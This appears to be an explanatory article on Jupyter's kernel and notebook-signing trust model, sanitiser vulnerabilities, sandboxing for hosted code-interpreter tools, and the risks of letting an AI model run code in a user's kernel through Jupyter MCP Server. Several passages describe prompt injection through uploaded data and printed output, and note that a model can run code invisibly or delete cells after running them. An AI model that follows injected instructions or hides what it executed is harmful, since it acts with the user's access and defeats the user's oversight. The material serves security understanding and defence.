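# The Jupyter kernel trust model and code-interpreter tools for language models

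## Kernels, notebooks and code-interpreter tools

Jupyter is a family of open-source programs for running code, most often Python, in small pieces and keeping the code next to its results. Scientists, analysts and students use it through a web browser to edit notebooks, which are files that hold code cells, text cells and the saved outputs of the code. When someone runs a cell, the code goes to a kernel, a process that executes it and keeps its variables in memory so that later cells can use them.

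Hosted code-interpreter tools offer language models much the same thing. The model writes Python, and a service runs it on the provider's machines and returns the output.

A Jupyter kernel runs whatever code it receives. "We have no desire to limit what can be done with a notebook," Jupyter's developers write in their security documentation, because the software is meant to run arbitrary code. Safety therefore has to come from outside the kernel, through controls on who can send it code, which account it runs under, how its process is isolated and which network connections are allowed.

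### One cell, from the browser to the kernel and back

A notebook is stored as a structured text file with the extension .ipynb. The browser that displays it, the file and the kernel do not communicate directly with one another. Jupyter's *Architecture* describes the Jupyter Server as the communication hub between them.

Opening a notebook normally starts a kernel for it. According to Jupyter's *Architecture Diagrams*, the browser sends the server the notebook's name, path and required kernel type. The server launches the kernel on its own machine, unless someone has configured another launcher, then records which notebook goes with which kernel.

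Suppose the user has already run a cell containing `total = 2 + 3` and now runs a second one, `print(total)`.

1. The browser sends the text of the cell to the server over a websocket, a connection that stays open in both directions.
2. The server forwards the text to the kernel in an `execute_request` message. Messages on this leg carry a code computed from their contents and a secret key that the server and the kernel share, so the kernel can reject a message from a program that lacks the key.
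3. The kernel announces on a broadcast channel that it is busy, runs the line, and publishes the text "5" on the same channel.
4. It sends an `execute_reply`, which reports success or gives the error, and then announces that it is idle.
5. The server relays all this to the browser. Each message from the kernel includes a copy of the header of the request that caused it, and the browser uses that copy to put the "5" under the right cell.

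To save a notebook, the browser sends it to the server, which writes the file. The kernel receives only the text of the cells that someone runs.

The second cell could use `total` because the process that ran the first cell was still alive. An ordinary Python script ends when its last line finishes, and the operating system reclaims its memory. A kernel instead waits for the next request and runs it in the same namespace, the table of names and values that Jupyter's messaging specification reserves for the user's variables. Two browser windows connected to one kernel see the same variables. Deleting a cell from the notebook does not delete the variables it created, because the kernel has no copy of the notebook. Restarting the kernel replaces the process, which clears the variables.

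A kernel can return a result in several formats in one message, such as plain text, an image or HTML, and the browser picks one to display. HTML can contain JavaScript, which runs in the browser, so code from a notebook can run there as well as in the kernel. Jupyter's notebook signatures apply only to the browser, where they determine whether saved outputs may run scripts when someone opens the file.

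### The account behind the kernel

The kernel is an ordinary process. If it fails to shut down on request, the server stops it with the same operating-system signals that would stop any other program. Like other processes, it normally inherits the account of the process that started it, so if Ana starts a Jupyter Server from her terminal, the kernel runs under her account. When code in the kernel opens a file, the operating system checks whether Ana's account may open it, but not whether Ana typed or read the code.

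A three-line cell is enough to show what follows:

```python
import pathlib, subprocess
print([f.name for f in (pathlib.Path.home() / ".ssh").iterdir()])
subprocess.run(["pip", "download", "numpy"])
```

If the computer's owner uses SSH to log in to other machines, the second line prints the names of the files in the folder where SSH keeps its keys. Python could also read those files. The third line starts a separate program, Python's package installer, which downloads a package from the internet. Code could use the same internet connection to send data out.

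Nothing in the `execute_request` message would prevent any of this. Its fields contain the code and options such as whether to record the cell in the history and whether to stop queued cells after an error, but none of them sets permissions. The separate namespace doesn't prevent it either, because it keeps the user's variables apart from the kernel's own but doesn't restrict access to files or the network.

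Granting someone partial access to a Jupyter Server is hard. The server can label each request as reading, writing or executing, and an administrator can install rules that allow some and refuse others. But a person who is allowed to execute code and not to write files can still write them from Python. Jupyter's developers therefore advise treating permission to execute as equivalent to nearly all the others. Anyone who gets past the server's login, which requires a secret token by default, in practice has the same access as the user who started the server.

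### The other kernel

A Jupyter kernel shares little with an operating-system kernel beyond the name. The operating-system kernel is the central part of Linux, Windows or macOS. It controls the hardware, and every other program, including a Jupyter kernel, has to go through it to open a file, start a process or use the network. These requests are called system calls. Here, "kernel" on its own always means the Jupyter kind, and the other is called the "operating-system kernel".

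### Code-interpreter tools

To let a model run code, a developer adds a code-interpreter tool to their request to the provider. In the example in Google's *Code execution*, a developer asks a Gemini model for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. The model writes a function that tests for primes and a loop that collects 50 of them. Google's service runs the code, which prints 5117. That output enters the model's context, the material it uses to produce its next words, and the model then writes its answer. The developer gets the code, its result and the text as separate items and can inspect each one.

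Often nobody reads the code that a model runs through a code-interpreter tool. According to the guide to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a model can keep rewriting and rerunning failing code until it succeeds, so one question may lead to several unread programs. People who have never written Python also use the tool. According to Breuss, in *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, it handles file uploads and data analysis in ChatGPT.

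These tools resemble a notebook to differing degrees. OpenAI warns developers that Python objects in memory disappear when the environment expires, which implies that they last until then, as they would in a kernel. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a setup less like a notebook, in which Anthropic's model Claude writes a Python file and runs it with a shell command. Each run is a new process, so only files carry over from one to the next. Variables survive between requests only with tool versions dated January 2026 or later, and only when the developer uses a feature that lets code in the environment call other tools. Files carry over to the next request only if the developer passes back an identifier for the earlier environment.

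The period during which a provider keeps one such environment, with its files and any variables, is a session. Providers differ on how long it lasts. (Jupyter's own documentation uses "session" for the server's record of which notebook goes with which kernel, a different thing.)

The hosted tool runs code on the provider's machine, which, unlike Ana's laptop, does not hold her SSH keys. But a model now writes the code, and it reads material from people Ana has never met. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows instructions hidden in data it reads. Suppose Ana uploads a spreadsheet of customer comments, and one comment tells the model to do something else with the file. The model receives the comment in the same context as Ana's request and may write code that carries it out. The customer can cause this without logging in or sending any code. Whatever the code prints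 also enters the context, so it can carry injected instructions too. A model can also cause harm without an attacker, for example by deleting the wrong file.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Providers run code from many customers on the same physical machines, so they need stronger isolation than a separate account for each customer. The main options differ in what the code still shares with the host machine.

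A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares its host's operating-system kernel. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, explain that code in a Linux container makes system calls directly to that kernel, so a flaw in how the kernel handles a call may let the code escape. An operator can block some calls, but programs that need them then break. *Firecracker* cites a count of 224 different system calls that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs to run without problems, and allowing all of them leaves a lot of the kernel exposed.

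gVisor, an open-source project, puts a substitute in between. It intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in its own code, while to the host it looks like one more application, with tight restrictions. When a program inside asks for its own process number, for example, gVisor looks the number up in its own table and the host receives no call at all. Other requests do lead to calls on the host, from a limited list, but gVisor makes those calls itself and never passes the program's own call through. The gVisor project argues that an attacker would have to defeat both its code and the host's operating-system kernel, which have no code in common. The price is that a program cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor has not reimplemented.

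A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, started for one workload. It shares the host's physical hardware and depends on the host's virtualization software, including a program that supplies its virtual disk and network. Firecracker is Amazon's version of that program. Ordinary virtual machines usually take seconds to start, which may be longer than the code itself runs. Agache and colleagues report that a Firecracker microVM starts running the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. Much of the gain comes from leaving out features. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaced, has more than 1.4 million. The smaller codebase also gives an attacker less code to exploit.

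Both teams are describing their own products, and the Firecracker figures come from Amazon's engineers. Still, the two teams agree that a plain container gives the least protection. The gVisor project itself calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation in one document, but its *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware alone makes a system more secure. Neither approach removes the risk that one program may infer another's data from effects such as timing when they share a processor. gVisor leaves that problem to the host and the hardware.

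Product pages use these words loosely. OpenAI calls its tool's environment a "container" but defines it as a fully sandboxed virtual machine. Agache and colleagues note that the confusion arises because people use "container" both for a way of packaging software and for the Linux mechanism that usually isolates it. So a reader cannot tell from the word "container" on a product page whether a customer's code shares an operating-system kernel with anyone else's.

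Isolation from the host also does not limit how code uses the access it has inside the sandbox. A program inside gVisor can read and write the files its operator has mapped in and make network connections. An attacker who gains control of that program gets the same access without escaping. Providers have to restrict this access separately. Anthropic, for example, gives its containers no internet access, so the third line of the cell above would fail there.

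### Four questions about any kernel

For any place where a kernel runs, four questions bring out most of what matters to its security.

- Who wrote the code? It may be the person at the keyboard, a colleague who sent a notebook, a model, or a stranger whose text the model followed.
- Whose rights does it run with? On a laptop these are the rights of a user account. In a cloud service the code may also be able to use a cloud identity, with permissions over storage or databases far from the machine it runs on.
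- What separates it from other people? A service with many tenants, meaning customers who share it and should not be able to reach one another, needs some barrier between their kernels. It also needs to send each tenant to the right kernel, and a mistake there can undo a good barrier.
- What can it reach? The answer covers files, passwords and keys, other machines on the internal network, and the internet.

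For Ana's notebook on her own laptop, the answers are that she wrote the code, it runs under her account, nobody else uses the machine, and the code can reach everything she can. If she runs a cell from a notebook that a stranger sent her, only the first answer changes, but the stranger's code can now read her keys. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Code in a microVM may be very well isolated from other tenants and still be able to copy a company's database to anywhere on the internet if it has an open network and a powerful cloud identity.

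## Notebook signing: which outputs Jupyter trusts

In early versions of IPython, the project that Jupyter grew out of, a notebook could run code as soon as a user opened it, so users couldn't protect themselves just by not running its cells. Version 2.0 introduced a security model that was meant to ensure that no code runs just because a user has opened a notebook that someone else wrote. Once the user runs a cell, its code may still do anything.

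### Why a saved output can be dangerous

A Python script does nothing until someone runs it, but a notebook also contains saved outputs, which the browser displays as soon as the file opens, without involving the kernel. If an output is HTML containing JavaScript, the browser runs that JavaScript as part of the Jupyter page unless something blocks it.

Ana is logged in to her Jupyter Server, and her browser keeps a cookie that proves it. A script inside the page can therefore make the same requests as Jupyter's own buttons, and the server cannot distinguish them. The script could connect to a kernel and send an `execute_request` containing any Python code, which would run under Ana's account. It could also read files or open a terminal through the server. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs inside a site where the victim is logged in.

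Jupyter trusts an output only if the current user ran the code that produced it. HTML and JavaScript work normally in trusted outputs. In all other outputs, Jupyter blocks JavaScript and sanitises HTML, removing the parts that could run a script and displaying the rest. It always applies these restrictions to text cells, which are written in a simple formatting language called Markdown and can include HTML, even when the user wrote them.

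Before version 2.0, people put JavaScript and CSS in Markdown cells to change how their notebooks looked. Version 2.0 strips out both. Styling still works from an HTML output, but only in a trusted notebook. The developers accepted this inconvenience as part of the trust model.

### How Jupyter computes a signature

While a notebook is open, Jupyter can track which outputs the user produced, but that information must also persist after the user closes the file. A plain note inside the notebook would be unreliable, since a stranger could write "these outputs are trusted" into the file before sending it.

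Jupyter uses a signature instead, a short code that depends on the notebook's contents and on a secret key. The program that computes it belongs to nbformat, the Python package that reads and writes notebook files, and its source is IPython's *Utilities for signing notebooks*. By default it uses HMAC, a standard way of combining a key with a message, together with the hash function SHA-256. A hash function turns any amount of data into a number of fixed length, here 256 bits, and even a tiny change to the data gives an unrelated number. With H for SHA-256, K for the key and m for the message, the signature is:

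```
HMAC(K, m) = H( (K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )
```

Here ‖ joins two byte strings, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or, and ipad and opad are fixed constants. K₀ is the key adjusted to 64 bytes, the block size of SHA-256.

The first time Jupyter needs a signing key, it draws 1,024 bytes from the operating system's random number generator, writes them to a file called `notebook_secret` in the user's Jupyter data directory, and sets the file's permissions so that other ordinary accounts cannot read it. HMAC first hashes any key longer than 64 bytes down to the length of the hash, so this key is effectively 32 bytes long, which is still far too long to guess.

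The message is the entire notebook, including code cells, text cells, outputs and metadata. Jupyter feeds the contents to the hash item by item, with field names in sorted order. Because it hashes the contents and not the raw file, changing the file's indentation doesn't affect the signature, but changing one letter in a comment does. Someone without Ana's key cannot compute her server's signature, even if they know the algorithm and have the notebook.

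The server stores the signature in a database, `nbsignatures.db`, which by default is in the same directory as the key. Each entry records the algorithm, the signature and the time the server last looked it up. The table also has a column for the file's path, but the code that adds entries leaves it empty. Trust therefore depends on the notebook's contents, not its path, so a trusted notebook stays trusted if Ana renames it or copies it to another folder.

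The database holds up to 65,535 signatures, which take up about 12 megabytes. Beyond that, the code deletes the least recently used quarter, so a notebook that Ana has not opened for years may come back untrusted. If the database is corrupt, the code renames it, starts an empty one and warns that she may have to rerun her notebooks. Losing signatures in either case is safe, because a missing signature can only make a notebook less trusted.

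### Why the signature also covers the code

The signature affects only the browser, so users can run cells in an untrusted notebook just as they can in a trusted one. "Trusted" does not mean that the code is safe to run.

Because the digest includes the code, if Ana corrects a typo in a comment with an ordinary text editor, the scripts in her charts stop working the next time she opens the notebook in Jupyter, even though no output has changed. Including the code also protects her if someone replaces the code above one of her charts and leaves the chart alone, because her server will not present the old chart as a trusted result of the new code.

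IPython 2.0 stored a notebook's signature in the notebook's metadata. Min RK's *Merge pull request #7244 from minrk/rm-signature* moved it into a local database. The old format had room for only one signature, so if Bob saved a notebook that Alice had signed, his signature replaced hers. Now each of them has a separate list of signatures, and if Alice restores an old copy of her notebook from a backup, her server can still recognise it.

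When Jupyter stored signatures in notebook metadata, only the key prevented forgery, because an attacker who writes a notebook also writes its metadata. Now that signatures are stored in a database, an attacker would also need to add an entry to the victim's database, and anyone who can do that from the victim's account can already run code there. The key now helps mainly if someone can alter the database file but cannot read the key.

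### From opening to saving

The life of a notebook in one session goes as follows.

1. When the user opens the file, the server computes its signature with the user's key and looks for it in the database.
2. The server marks every code cell as trusted if it finds a match and as untrusted if it does not. These marks overwrite any that the file already contained, so a stranger gains nothing by adding them.
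3. The browser displays the saved outputs. In trusted cells it runs their scripts, and in untrusted cells it sanitises the HTML and leaves the JavaScript out.
4. When the user runs a cell, Jupyter trusts the new output at once, whatever the state of the cells around it.
5. When the user saves, the server checks every code cell. If all of them pass, it adds a signature for the new contents to the database. If even one fails, it adds none.

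Jupyter decides whether to trust each output separately while the notebook is open, but decides for the whole file when it next loads the notebook. The saved file doesn't record which cells were trusted.

A cell passes the check on saving if it carries the trusted mark or if its outputs could not contain a script. The test for scripts is crude, and printed text and error messages always pass it. The other two output types are `execute_result`, the value of a cell's last line, and `display_data`, something the code explicitly displays, such as a chart. An output of either type fails if it has any field besides its type, execution number and metadata. According to nbformat's description of the file format, both types keep their content in a field called `data`, so in practice all outputs of these types fail, including plain text.

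A cell containing `print(total)` would therefore pass without the mark, while a cell whose last line is just `total` would not, although both display 5. The source once defined a list of harmless formats (plain text, PNG and JPEG), but Min RK deleted it in the change that introduced the database, and the current code makes no exception for those formats. This strict rule is safe, but it can needlessly leave a colleague's notebook untrusted even when it contains only numbers.

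If a stranger's notebook has only printed text in its outputs, the server will sign it when Ana saves it, even if she has run nothing. This is harmless because the outputs contain no script that the signature would allow to run.

Rerunning a notebook is not always possible. It may need software that the user does not have, or take hours. Jupyter therefore lets users declare trust themselves, either from the File menu or with a command:

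```
jupyter trust analysis.ipynb
```

Both methods compute the signature and add it to the database without examining the outputs, so the user is trusting everything in the file, including any script that sanitising had blocked. Running `jupyter trust --reset` deletes the database and creates a new key, which makes every notebook the user had signed untrusted.

### Alice's notebook on Bob's computer

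Suppose Alice sends Bob a notebook with three code cells. The first loads a file of sales figures and prints the number of rows. The second displays the figures as an HTML table. The third draws an interactive chart in HTML and JavaScript.

When Bob opens Alice's notebook, his server computes a signature with his key and finds no match, because he has never saved the notebook. He sees the number of rows and the table stripped of active content. The chart does not work because it depends on its script. None of Alice's code has run, as the trust model guarantees.

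He then runs all the cells. Alice's code now runs with his permissions, and sanitising would not stop a malicious line in it. The chart appears and responds to his mouse because Jupyter trusts outputs from his own session.

When he saves, all three cells pass the trust check, and Jupyter adds a signature for the notebook to his database. The next morning his server finds the matching signature, and the chart's script runs as soon as the file opens. By Jupyter's test, the current user produced this output, because he ran the cells. But Alice wrote every line of them, so she decided what the script does.

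Bob's signature now covers Alice's script, but this is mostly not a weakness, because if she meant harm, her Python code had a better opportunity to do it when he ran it. The signature does make the effect last, though. A script in a saved output runs again every time Bob opens the notebook, even after he restarts the kernel. The same rule applies to output from code that a language model wrote and ran in his session.

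If Bob had rerun only the third cell, the chart would have worked for the rest of the session, but the table would have stayed sanitised. When he saved the notebook, the server would have stored no signature because he had not produced the table. The next day the chart would have been untrusted too, even though he made it himself. To fix that, he could rerun the second cell or clear its output, then save again.

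### Sharing trust with colleagues

If Bob sends the notebook back with his new outputs, Alice has the same problem. Her key differs from his, so her server finds no match. The same thing happens to one person who works on two computers with separate keys.

Jupyter suggests three remedies. Colleagues can rerun each notebook they receive, or they can mark it as trusted by hand, which the documentation calls "annoying, but easy". The third option is to share a signature database for the length of a project, by pointing everyone's configuration at one directory:

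```python
c.NotebookNotary.data_dir = "/path/to/signature_dir"
```

The documentation describes this as sharing the database, but according to the nbformat source, the directory also holds the signing key. Without a shared key, Alice and Bob would compute different signatures for the same notebook, and neither would find the other's entries. Jupyter makes the key file readable only by the account that created it, so colleagues with separate accounts have to loosen its permissions first.

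Another difficulty is that a shared directory is often on a network drive. According to the documentation for version 6 of Jupyter's notebook server, SQLite, the software used for the database, does not work well on NFS, a common system for network drives. If the server cannot write the database to disk, it keeps signatures in memory, and they are lost when it stops.

Sharing also weakens the guarantee. Every member of the group can now sign notebooks for all the others, so an output is trusted if any of them ran the code. If one member saves a notebook with a malicious output, it will run in the browser of each colleague who opens the file, with that colleague's access. This is presumably why Jupyter recommends a separate configuration for the collaboration, so that the shared key doesn't apply to a person's other notebooks. Reading and rerunning a colleague's notebook takes longer, but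 each member then decides whether to trust the code.

### When sanitising failed

The signature check only decides whether outputs get the strict treatment. If a notebook fails the check, safety depends on the sanitiser, which must block every HTML feature that could lead to a script running and has several times failed to do so. The table lists the main published cases by CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws. JupyterLab and Jupyter Notebook are the project's two browser interfaces, and Jupyter Notebook has shared much of JupyterLab's code since version 7.

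| Flaw | Where the hostile content was | What the victim did | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-32797 | Notebook | Opened it | JupyterLab 3.1.4, 3.0.17, 2.3.2, 2.2.10 and 1.2.21 |
| CVE-2021-32798 | Notebook | Opened it | Jupyter Notebook 6.4.1 |
| CVE-2024-43805 | Markdown cell or Markdown file | Opened the notebook or previewed the file | JupyterLab 4.2.5 and 3.6.8, Jupyter Notebook 7.2.2 |
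| CVE-2026-42557 | Saved HTML output | Clicked a button in it | JupyterLab 4.5.7, Jupyter Notebook 7.5.6 |
| CVE-2026-40171 | Notebook | Clicked a control in it | JupyterLab 4.5.7, Jupyter Notebook 7.5.6 |
| CVE-2026-73415 | SVG image | Opened it in the image viewer, then in a new tab | JupyterLab 4.6.2 and 4.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-73417 | Settings file | Imported it, or nothing if the attacker could write to a shared settings folder | JupyterLab 4.6.2 and 4.5.10 |

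#### Code that ran on opening

The two flaws from 2021 broke the central rules outright. Untrusted HTML got past the sanitiser, and as a result untrusted code ran.

The JupyterLab flaw arose because the sanitiser did not clean the `action` attribute of HTML forms, which tells the browser where to send a form's contents. The project's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-4952-P58Q-6CRX* (2021), credits Guillaume Jeanne of Google and describes the flaw as remote code execution that "requires user action to open a notebook". That condition is less reassuring here than in many programs, because the security model is meant to make opening a notebook safe. The project issued fixes for five release lines, going back to version 1.2.

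Jupyter Notebook, by contrast, relied on a deprecated version of Caja, a sanitiser written by Google, that had a publicly known bypass, according to NVD's *CVE-2021-32798*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. A malicious notebook could use the bypass to run a script when opened, and the script could use Jupyter's own interfaces to run code on the victim's computer. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-32798 log*, kept by the Linux distribution's security team, lists all versions before 6.4.1 as affected. Jupyter's security documentation still names Caja as the sanitiser for Markdown cells, so the page describes the intended model better than the current software.

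CVE-2024-43805 is subtler because the hostile HTML did not need a script of its own. The attack, called DOM clobbering, relies on the fact that browsers let a page's scripts refer to some HTML elements by name, as though they were variables. If an attacker adds an element with the right name, a legitimate script may use it in place of the value it was looking for, and then do something its programmers never intended. Jupyter always treats HTML in Markdown cells as untrusted and sanitises it, but the HTML that remained could still influence Jupyter's own code.

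According to the project's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-9Q39-RMJ3-P4R2* (2024), an attacker could access any data the victim could and send requests as the victim. The signature offered no protection, because Markdown cells go through the sanitiser in every notebook, trusted or not. The fix made the sanitiser stricter. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2536* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, includes the project's warning that the change could break the display of some Markdown. A setting called `allowNamedProperties` restores the old behaviour, but a site that turns it on to display old documents correctly also brings back the vulnerability.

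The 2025 record is milder. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Jupyterlab package* lists one flaw, in which links inside mathematical formulas lacked a protective attribute, and reports no impact on default installations.

#### Code that ran on a click

In 2026 the project fixed a flaw unlike the earlier ones. It involved JupyterLab's command linker, which lets a button run a named JupyterLab command when clicked. According to NixOS's *Nixpkgs security tracker*, the sanitiser permitted the attributes that name a command, even in untrusted HTML. The command linker also responded to clicks anywhere on the page, without checking whether a button belonged to JupyterLab or to saved output. One click on a disguised button in an untrusted notebook could therefore run any JupyterLab command, including commands that execute code.

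The attack left several of the trust model's rules literally intact. No JavaScript from the notebook ran, and nothing happened merely because the user opened the file. JupyterLab's own script did the damage. But the model also depends on the assumption that code runs only after the user decides to run it, and someone who clicks what looks like an ordinary button in a saved table has not decided to run code.

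The related flaw, CVE-2026-40171, let an attacker combine the same mechanism with JupyterLab's help command to steal the token that proves a user has logged in. With the token, the attacker could take over the victim's Jupyter session, read and change files, and run code. NixOS notes that the hostile controls could look identical to real ones, so even careful users had little way to tell them apart. Jupyter's *Security releases* announced the fixes for both flaws together. Users who could not upgrade could work around the token theft by disabling the affected help extensions or setting the sanitiser's `allowCommandLinker` option to false.

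#### Files that have no signature

Jupyter signs only notebooks, but people open other files in JupyterLab too. An SVG image, for example, can contain scripts. The image viewer mishandled temporary addresses, so if a user opened a malicious SVG from the viewer in a new tab, its script could run as part of the JupyterLab site and from there run code on the server. NixOS also records a flaw in JupyterLab's list of available extensions. JupyterLab did not check the type of the links that extension authors supplied, so clicking the name of a malicious extension could run a script before the user had installed anything.

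The last case in the table needed even less from the victim. JupyterLab users can exchange preferences in a file called `overrides.json`. OSV's *CVE-2026-73417* (2026) reports that JupyterLab inserted two of these preferences, which set margin widths, into the page without proper checks, so a crafted settings file could run code with the user's access. Normally the victim had to import the file. But where several people shared a settings folder, an attacker who could write to it could plant a file that JupyterLab applied automatically, without the victim opening anything from the attacker.

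## One person's Jupyter server, and a model given access to it

Notebook signatures protect Ana from files that other people send her. Someone who can connect to her Jupyter Server doesn't need to send a file, because the server forwards any code they type to a kernel, which runs it. The security of a personal server therefore depends mainly on its login.

### The token and the password

By default, a Jupyter Server generates a random token when it starts and prints it in the terminal as part of a web address. Opening that address logs the browser in and stores a cookie, so Ana needs the token again only if she switches browsers, clears her cookies or starts a server on another port. She can also paste the token into the login form, and a program can send it in a header with each request.

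A token in an address is easy to leak, for instance in a screenshot or a pasted link. The command `jupyter server list` also prints the token of every running server that uses one. If Ana prefers a password, `jupyter server password` prompts her for one and stores a hash of it in a configuration file. The server then uses no token unless she configures one.

Browsers attach cookies to requests automatically, including some requests that another website triggers. Jupyter guards against cross-site request forgery (XSRF) by requiring its own pages to send back a second value. Programs that send the token in a header can skip that step, because browsers don't add that header automatically.

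Two lines of configuration remove the login altogether:

```python
c.ServerApp.token = ""
c.ServerApp.password = ""
```

Jupyter marks this "NOT RECOMMENDED" unless something else restricts access. An organisation may reasonably do it if a gateway in front of the server already checks logins. But if the server accepts connections from other machines and nothing else restricts access, anyone who can reach its port can run Python under Ana's account without exploiting any flaw. If the server listens only on localhost, other machines cannot reach it, though other people with accounts on the same computer could still connect.

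### Permissions after login

Version 2.0 of Jupyter Server split access control into authentication, which establishes who sent a request, and authorisation, which decides whether that user may perform the requested action. For authentication, an identity provider checks the token, password or cookie and returns a user, or nothing if the check fails. For authorisation, an authorizer receives the user, an action and a resource, and returns true or false. If it returns false, the server rejects the request with "403 Forbidden".

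The server derives the action from the type of request. Requests that fetch something count as "read", requests that create, change or delete something count as "write", and connections to a kernel or a terminal count as "execute". The resource is the part of the server that the request concerns. These are the main ones:

| Resource | Read | Write | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files (`contents`) | Read files | Create, change and delete files | – |
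| `kernels` | List kernels and their status | Start, stop and restart kernels | Send code and receive results |
| `terminals` | List terminals | Start and stop terminals | Run shell commands |
| `sessions` | See which notebook uses which kernel | Change those links, which includes starting and stopping kernels | – |
| `nbconvert` | Convert notebooks to other formats | – | – |
| `server` | – | Shut the server down | – |

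Permission to execute code allows nearly everything else in the table, since code in a kernel can change files or kill the server's process. Even "read" permission can be harmful, because converting a notebook runs its code on some configurations.

Finer permissions are therefore useful mainly for people who should not run code at all, such as a colleague who only needs to look at results. A rule for that takes a few lines:

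```python
from jupyter_server.auth import Authorizer

class ReadOnly(Authorizer):
    def is_authorized(self, handler, user, action, resource):
        return action == "read" and resource != "nbconvert"

c.ServerApp.authorizer_class = ReadOnly
```

Without such a rule, authorisation is off, and the default authorizer returns true for every request.

The rule above would also lock Ana out of her own kernels, because it doesn't check the `user` argument. Checking the username would not help on a default server, where the identity provider generates a random identity for each browser and stores it in a cookie. A client that sends no cookie gets a new anonymous identity with every request. To treat people differently, Ana would have to install an identity provider that returns real names, because a valid token doesn't identify who sent it.

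### Running a cell through Jupyter MCP Server

Any program that has Ana's token has her access, including an AI assistant. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for software to offer tools to a language model. Jupyter MCP Server, which the company Datalayer maintains, uses it to let a model read, edit and run notebooks on an existing Jupyter Server. Pluto Security, which sells security software for AI tools, counted more than 400,000 downloads of Jupyter MCP Server in 2026.

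Suppose Ana has a notebook open in JupyterLab, with a table of sales figures loaded in a variable called `sales`. She asks her assistant which region lost the most revenue. With Jupyter MCP Server running as a separate program that accepts requests over HTTP, this happens:

1. The model calls the tool `use_notebook` with the notebook's name. Jupyter MCP Server finds that the notebook already has a running kernel and attaches to it, so the model and Ana now share one kernel.
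2. The model writes a few lines of Python and calls `insert_execute_code_cell`. Ana's assistant program sends this call to Jupyter MCP Server with a token of its own, separate from the Jupyter token.
3. Jupyter MCP Server checks that token and adds the cell to the notebook's collaborative document, the shared copy that JupyterLab displays. The cell appears on Ana's screen.
4. Jupyter MCP Server logs in to the Jupyter Server with Ana's Jupyter token and sends the code to the kernel. The code can use `sales` at once, because Ana's earlier cell left it in memory.
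5. Jupyter MCP Server writes the outputs into the document as they arrive and returns them to the assistant program as text and images. They enter the model's context, and the model answers Ana.

The tool can also run as an extension inside the Jupyter Server. The assistant program then presents the Jupyter token, which is the only token involved, and the extension uses the server's internal file and kernel managers without going over the network. According to Jupyter MCP Server's architecture page, these requests require Jupyter's own login. But the execute check in the table above applies to connections to a kernel, which the extension does not make. An administrator who has written permission rules should therefore test whether they still apply to these calls.

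Separate tokens provide limited protection. Someone who steals the assistant's token cannot log in to JupyterLab with it, but can still call the tools, some of which run code.

### What the model can reach

Jupyter MCP Server has eighteen tools of its own. According to Datalayer's *Getting started*, one lists all the files in the Jupyter Server's file system and another lists all its kernels. Others read, insert, overwrite, move and delete cells. The tools that run code matter most, because they let the model reach everything that Ana's account can, regardless of the other tools.

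Sharing the kernel also gives the model access to things that are not on the disk. If Ana typed a database password at a prompt this morning, the kernel may still have the connection open, and the model's code can use it to query the database without the password. The model isn't limited to the notebook Ana mentioned, because `use_notebook` accepts the identifier of any live kernel on the server.

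A caller can ask for a fresh kernel instead. On the same Jupyter Server, only its variables are separate, although the architecture page describes the kernel as isolated. The new process runs under the same account, with access to the same files and network.

Whatever a cell prints enters the model's context, so if the model runs on a provider's machines, the output leaves Ana's computer. She avoids uploading the whole sales file, but the provider receives any rows the model displays.

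### "Did the current user do this?"

Jupyter's developers reduce trust in notebook outputs to whether the current user produced them. If Ana typed a cell and ran it, she did. If the model wrote the cell, Ana asked for an analysis but did not write the code, and unless her assistant program stopped for her approval, she did not decide to run it either. If the model was following an instruction hidden in a customer's comment, the customer had more say over the code than she did.

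Jupyter cannot make these distinctions. The code reaches the kernel with Ana's credentials, and Datalayer explains that in the ordinary single-user setup, Jupyter MCP Server uses one credential for every request. Jupyter can only test whether the current user did something, so it treats the code as Ana's.

Whether Jupyter signs the resulting output depends on how the tool saves it. If the notebook is open in JupyterLab, the output goes into the collaborative document, and Jupyter runs its usual check when it saves the document. The result depends on each cell's trusted mark and outputs, not on who wrote the code or which program sent it. If the model's cell is marked as trusted, Jupyter signs its output along with Ana's, and any script in it will run whenever she opens the file. If the cell isn't marked, a single chart from the model leaves the whole notebook unsigned.

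In an earlier version of the extension's source, if the notebook is closed, Datalayer's code runs the cell, replaces its outputs in the notebook file and saves the file without calling the signing code. The new contents match no stored signature, so the notebook is untrusted the next time it opens, and so are the charts that Ana made herself.

The same code stores ordinary text output, including text from `print`, as an `execute_result`, a type that fails the trust check when the notebook is saved. If the model prints even one number, the notebook can therefore stay untrusted until Ana reruns the cell or manually marks the notebook as trusted.

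This errs on the safe side. The code also labels all the text it saves as plain text, so a browser would show any HTML in it as characters rather than run it. But this caution may lead Ana to use the Trust Notebook command, which signs everything in the file without examining it.

The signature is the smaller worry, because the model's code has already run under Ana's account by the time Jupyter determines whether to sign the output.

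### Why people connect a model anyway

A model that runs code in Ana's own kernel can start work immediately because her data is loaded, her packages are installed, and results that took an hour to compute are still in memory. A hosted code interpreter begins with an empty, disposable session, so she would have to upload the data, and a package she needs might be missing.

She can also watch the model work, because its cells appear next to their outputs in the notebook she has open. She can correct a cell and run it again. Readable code in a notebook is a much better record than a number in a chat answer.

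That record has gaps. The tool `execute_code` sends code to the kernel without creating a cell, and according to *Jupyter MCP Server*, a copy of the project's README, it also accepts shell commands. The notebook keeps no record of code run this way. The model can overwrite or delete a cell after running it. Jupyter MCP Server can log tool calls and code runs to a file, but only if someone turns logging on. Reading a cell after it has run doesn't restore anything the cell deleted.

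Sharing variables is risky even without an attacker. If the model filters `sales` to one region and stores the result under the same name, Ana's later cells will run without error and give wrong totals. Restarting the kernel fixes that but loses the hour's computation.

Prompt injection is worse here than in a hosted tool, because the code that the model writes runs among Ana's real files and keys.

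### What Datalayer recommends

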